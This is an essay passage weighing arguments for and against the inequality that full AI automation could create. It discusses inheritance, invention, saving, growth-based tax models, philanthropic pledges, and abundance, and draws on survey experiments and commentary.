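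Experiments support the idea that compensation is a persuasive argument for taxing the rich. University at Buffalo's *When do people support taxing the rich?* describes a British study of nearly 4,000 people. Reading that the pandemic had affected rich and poor unequally did not increase participants' support for taxing the rich. Support rose when participants also read that the government was responsible, either because of its lockdowns or because it had failed to tax excess profits. Alvarado's *Compensation and Tax Fairness* found further support for the theory in the United States, Australia, Chile and Argentina.

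Voters might therefore tolerate an AI fortune that came from luck but object if they thought the government had helped to create it. Critics could point to public research or subsidies. In the British experiment, the government's failure to tax a windfall was enough to prompt objections, and critics could say the same about almost any AI fortune. Scheve and Stasavage are more sceptical about such arguments in peacetime and doubt, for instance, that the 2008 bank bailouts were a reason to tax Silicon Valley.

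### Lawful ownership and gifts

The simplest defence of a machine owner's income is that she owns the machine. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario about an unusually good future, starts from existing ownership. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a critical response from 2026, the scenario ends with permanent property rights over space that reflect today's distribution of wealth, and with some people buying up other people's galaxies. The response objects to accepting this as a default, even if the poorest people would be rich by present standards.

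The best objection is that property rights are laws people wrote for a world where most of them could earn a living. A share certificate from 2026 establishes ownership of part of a company, but it is much less clear that it should establish ownership of a galaxy. *Dos Capital*, Zvi's commentary on Trammell and Patel's essay, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky mocking the assumption that human property rights are "inviolable laws of physics". A defender of property rights could reply that secure ownership prevents a struggle over everything AI makes valuable, and that people do not fully own something if they cannot give it to their children.

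Baute, Bellani and Hecht (2025), in *Deservingness of the Rich, Wealth Taxation, and the Paradox of Inheritance*, tested how people judge inherited wealth. Each of 6,018 Germans read about two imaginary rich people. For each, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the person deserved the wealth and their own support for higher taxes on it. The table shows how the ratings changed with the description of the rich person.

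| Change in the description | Deserves the wealth | Support for higher taxes |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million instead of €1 million | −0.19 | +0.42 |
| €50 million instead of €1 million | −0.38 | +0.68 |
| Spends mainly on luxuries, not charity | about −1 | about +1 |
| Inherited the money instead of making it as an entrepreneur | −1.19 | small increase |

Participants thought heirs deserved their money much less than entrepreneurs deserved theirs, but were hardly more willing to tax heirs. They were slightly more willing to tax managers of large companies than heirs. Replacement would produce this pattern, because people would admit that a fortune is undeserved and still not want to tax it. Participants may have thought that parents have a right to give money to their children, or that the family had already paid tax on it, but the experiment does not show which.

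Stumpf and Uebelmesser's German participants were clearly more willing to tax people from rich families than people from poor ones, perhaps because they judged the two side by side. If so, the appeal of lawful inheritance may depend on whether voters have self-made fortunes to compare it with, and under full automation there would eventually be none.

### Past invention

A founder's descendants could say that their family helped build the machines that support everyone. In early 2025 the Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quoted a No Set Gauge essay predicting that people will owe their importance to what they or someone close to them did before AI took over. Someone might explain a family's position by saying "my uncle was technical staff at OpenAI". The essay compares this to a noble family whose ancestor fought in a famous battle, and presents the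 prediction as a warning.

One objection is that the inventors owed a great deal to luck and to other people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2026) that there was "a certain randomness" to who ended up leading the fastest-growing AI companies, and that power had become concentrated "almost by accident". If the leaders of these companies do not claim to have earned their position, their grandchildren will find it harder to argue that they did. The grandchildren could reply that an invention that benefits everybody for centuries deserves a reward that lasts just as long, however lucky the inventor was.

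The entrepreneurs in Baute and colleagues' study had made their own money, so their high ratings are weak evidence of how much credit people would give an inventor's great-grandchild. A closer test would vary the number of generations between the inventor and the heir.

### Risk and foresight

Owners might also say that they saw the change coming, or that they saved while others spent. In a hypothetical from the same Astral Codex Ten post, everyone receives $50,000 a year from the government and investments grow a thousandfold in a year. After the first year, someone who saved half of the first payment has $25 million, while friends who spent everything have only their next $50,000. The friends had the same opportunity to save, so the saver has a better claim than an heir.

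But the argument justifies only a small part of the inequality in such a world. A person who started with $1 billion would have $1 trillion without being any thriftier than someone who started with less. Of two people with the same habits, the one born a year later would have a thousandth as much wealth. And if everyone had equally good AI advisers, as the No Set Gauge essay expects, nobody could claim to have invested more wisely. A defender could reply that people who backed AI companies before the boom had no such advisers and might have lost everything.

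Experiments have found that people accept more inequality when it comes from a risk someone chose to take, but those experiments involved gambles, not patient saving. Baute and colleagues expected people to prefer entrepreneurs to managers, partly because entrepreneurs take risks. Participants did prefer entrepreneurs, but the descriptions they read did not vary risk separately.

### Growth

Inequality can also be defended by what the capital will produce. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, responded to Trammell and Patel by arguing that open markets work much better than redistribution. Zvi, who describes the exchange, answers that prices may fall and quality may rise, but people without capital or wages will starve anyway. Someone who agrees with Tan could accept a small payment that prevents poverty and still argue that larger taxes would leave everyone worse off in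 the long run.

Automation changes this argument in two ways. As Trammell and Patel stress, it would no longer matter if taxes discouraged work, because nobody would need the work. But taxes on capital could do more damage, because capital might earn a higher return and the whole economy would depend on it. Suppose someone invests $100 for 30 years. At a 10% annual return she ends up with $1,745, or $432 if the government takes half of the return each year, which is 75% less. At a 20% return, the same tax leaves her with 93% less. The higher the return, the more a tax on it favors spending now over saving.

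Albrecht's reply to Trammell and Patel develops this objection. Suppose savers will invest only if they earn 4% after tax. If the government takes 20% of capital income, investments must earn 5% before tax. People stop replacing machines until capital is scarce enough to earn that much. Owners still get their 4%, but workers have less equipment and earn lower wages.

The loss is greater when machines can easily replace people, because capital then has to shrink further before its return rises. In the standard formula, ignoring depreciation, this tax reduces capital per dollar of output by 11% if θ (the measure of substitutability introduced at the beginning) is −1, and by 36% if θ is 0.5. So the technology that would make owners rich would also make taxing them more harmful. An international agreement would stop owners from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead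 of investing.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, agree that ordinary returns on capital are a poor thing to tax while people are still the main consumers, and propose taxing consumption instead. Suppose an owner can afford $100,000 worth of goods a year and her neighbour can afford nothing. If the government adds a 300% tax to every purchase and divides the revenue equally, the owner can buy $62,500 worth and the neighbour $37,500. The owner pays the same rate whether she spends this year or in twenty years, so the tax gives her no reason to save less. In their model without labour, a high enough consumption tax brings people as close to equality as the government wants without slowing growth.

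In practice, people would evade a very high consumption tax or avoid it by making things at home. Korinek and Lockwood therefore allow some taxation of capital if consumption taxes cannot go high enough. Albrecht argues against only one way of redistributing and acknowledges that governments could tax consumption or land, so he disagrees with Korinek and Lockwood about the transition less than their conclusions suggest.

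A consumption tax would raise little if owners consumed almost nothing. Korinek and Lockwood consider a later stage in which a few people, or AI systems acting for themselves, own nearly all capital and reinvest most of what it earns. The government would then have to tax the capital directly. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. If $100 of capital grows to $120 before the tax, the government takes $4.80 and leaves $115.20 to grow. If people are less willing to postpone consumption, the best rate rises to about 11%.

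The two analyses assume that owners respond differently to a tax on capital. Albrecht's savers stop investing when the after-tax return falls below what they require. The AI system in Korinek and Lockwood's model always reinvests the same share of its resources, so a tax slows growth only by the amount it removes. A billionaire who already has everything she wants might behave more like the AI system, while a retired couple living on shares might behave more like Albrecht's savers. The case for taxing capital is therefore stronger when its ownership is more concentrated.

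Korinek and Lockwood also separate ordinary returns from rents, which are returns above what was needed to attract the investment. A company might have built a data centre for a 10% return but earn 40% because it has few rivals. The government could take most of the extra 30 percentage points and the company would still have built it. But some high returns are a reward for risk. If nine similar projects failed, investors may have funded the tenth only because it could earn 40%.

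Growth therefore helps justify keeping money invested, but not letting owners consume far more than other people or keep their rents. Growth also doesn't require private owners, since a public fund could hold the same shares and pay the dividends to everyone. A supporter of private ownership would also have to argue that public officials invest badly or abuse the power that shares give them.

Most people may not find the growth argument very persuasive. Ferreira, Ramoglou and colleagues surveyed 3,954 people in the United States and Germany, and a large majority favoured limits on the incomes of top executives and the wealth of entrepreneurs. Making participants aware that such limits could reduce efficiency lowered their support only slightly. Elites might respond more strongly, since business students disliked waste much more than the public did and rich Americans were more likely to believe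 in trickle-down economics.

### Philanthropy and promises to share

An owner can admit that she does not deserve a fortune and promise to give it away. Amodei took a similar position in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that wealthy people have an obligation to help with the economic effects of AI. According to Fortune (2026), he also wrote that Anthropic's co-founders have committed to donating 80% of their wealth. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saddened that many rich people in technology now see philanthropy as "inevitably fraudulent or useless".

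Scott Alexander made a more light-hearted version of the argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, the same month. Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* concludes that in the worst case, readers will own a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies. The blog's *Open Thread 415* calculates that if the economy grew a hundredfold, redistributing 1% of wealth would keep people without savings as well off as they are today. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

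The main objection is that donors decide how much to give, to whom and for how long. Trammell and Ho imagine a society in which robot owners all keep giving because each wants to stay on good terms with the others. They warn that a shock could end this arrangement, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on it. Even a promise built into a company's structure can change. OpenAI limited its investors to 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to a nonprofit. In late 2024 it announced a plan to restructure, and one investor spoke of wanting to remove the cap. Donors could answer that they can start giving at once, while governments may take decades to agree on a tax.

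Amodei supports taxes as well as giving. The Mainstream (2026) reports that he called for progressive taxation of AI profits and appealed to the self-interest of billionaires, warning that those who resist a fair version may get "a bad version designed by a mob". He also appeals to what the rich owe society. In a passage quoted by cyanbane in *soup of numbers and operations*, he recalls that the industrialists Rockefeller and Carnegie felt society had contributed enormously to their success, and says that the winners from AI should be willing to give away power as well as wealth.

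Some of these statements commit people to more than others. Elon Musk, the investor Vinod Khosla and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton have all endorsed a universal basic income, according to Trammell and Ho, but endorsing one does not fund it or amount to support for a particular tax. The Anthropic co-founders have pledged their own money, and the company has matched shares that its employees pledged to charity. OpenAI's cap bound its investors while it lasted. Only legislation would bind owners who had promised nothing. Amodei has proposed such legislation by calling for progressive taxation, but that does not show he has backed a specific bill.

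Philanthropy seems to make wealth more acceptable. In Baute and colleagues' German experiment, spending on charity instead of luxuries reduced support for higher taxes by about one point, a larger effect than the difference between €50 million and €1 million had. In the American experiment with real entrepreneurs, donations had a smaller effect, and only among poor participants. The German participants read about a person who already spent mainly on charity, so a promise to give later might persuade them less.

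### Abundance

Finally, some people argue that inequality needs no justification if everyone has plenty. Zvi makes this case against Trammell and Patel, though he doubts that the world they describe could last. He sees nothing wrong with one person having a million dollars and a nice apartment while another owns a distant galaxy. "What exactly are you going to do with the Andromeda galaxy?" he asks. He also cites a recent *Nature* review of studies, which concluded that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health. Those studies concern today's inequality, however.

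The best objection is that wealth becomes power, which Zvi accepts. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires only wanted to improve their gadgets. Graham now thinks that some of them have swayed elections, paid bribes for pardons and bought news media to promote their views. Trammell and Ho worry about owners who could use self-replicating drones. A comfortable income gives a person little security if someone else can take it away.

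One reply is to limit what money can buy in politics instead of redistributing it. Scheve and Stasavage provide some evidence that rich people's political spending matters less than critics fear, at least for taxes. Canada and Sweden abolished their inheritance taxes even though private money played a much smaller part in their politics than in America's. But that evidence comes from countries where owners still needed workers, soldiers and police officers.

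Baute and colleagues' results suggest that abundance would not make people indifferent to how much the richest have. Participants supported higher taxes on someone with €50 million than on someone with €10 million, although both could already buy almost anything. But the participants were not living in abundance, and they may have wanted the revenue for schools or hospitals. A spectator experiment could test the effect of abundance more directly by guaranteeing two workers a generous payment and then giving one of them a much larger bonus by lottery. If spectators redistributed less of the bonus as the guaranteed payment rose, that would suggest abundance can lead people to accept inequality, as desert does now.
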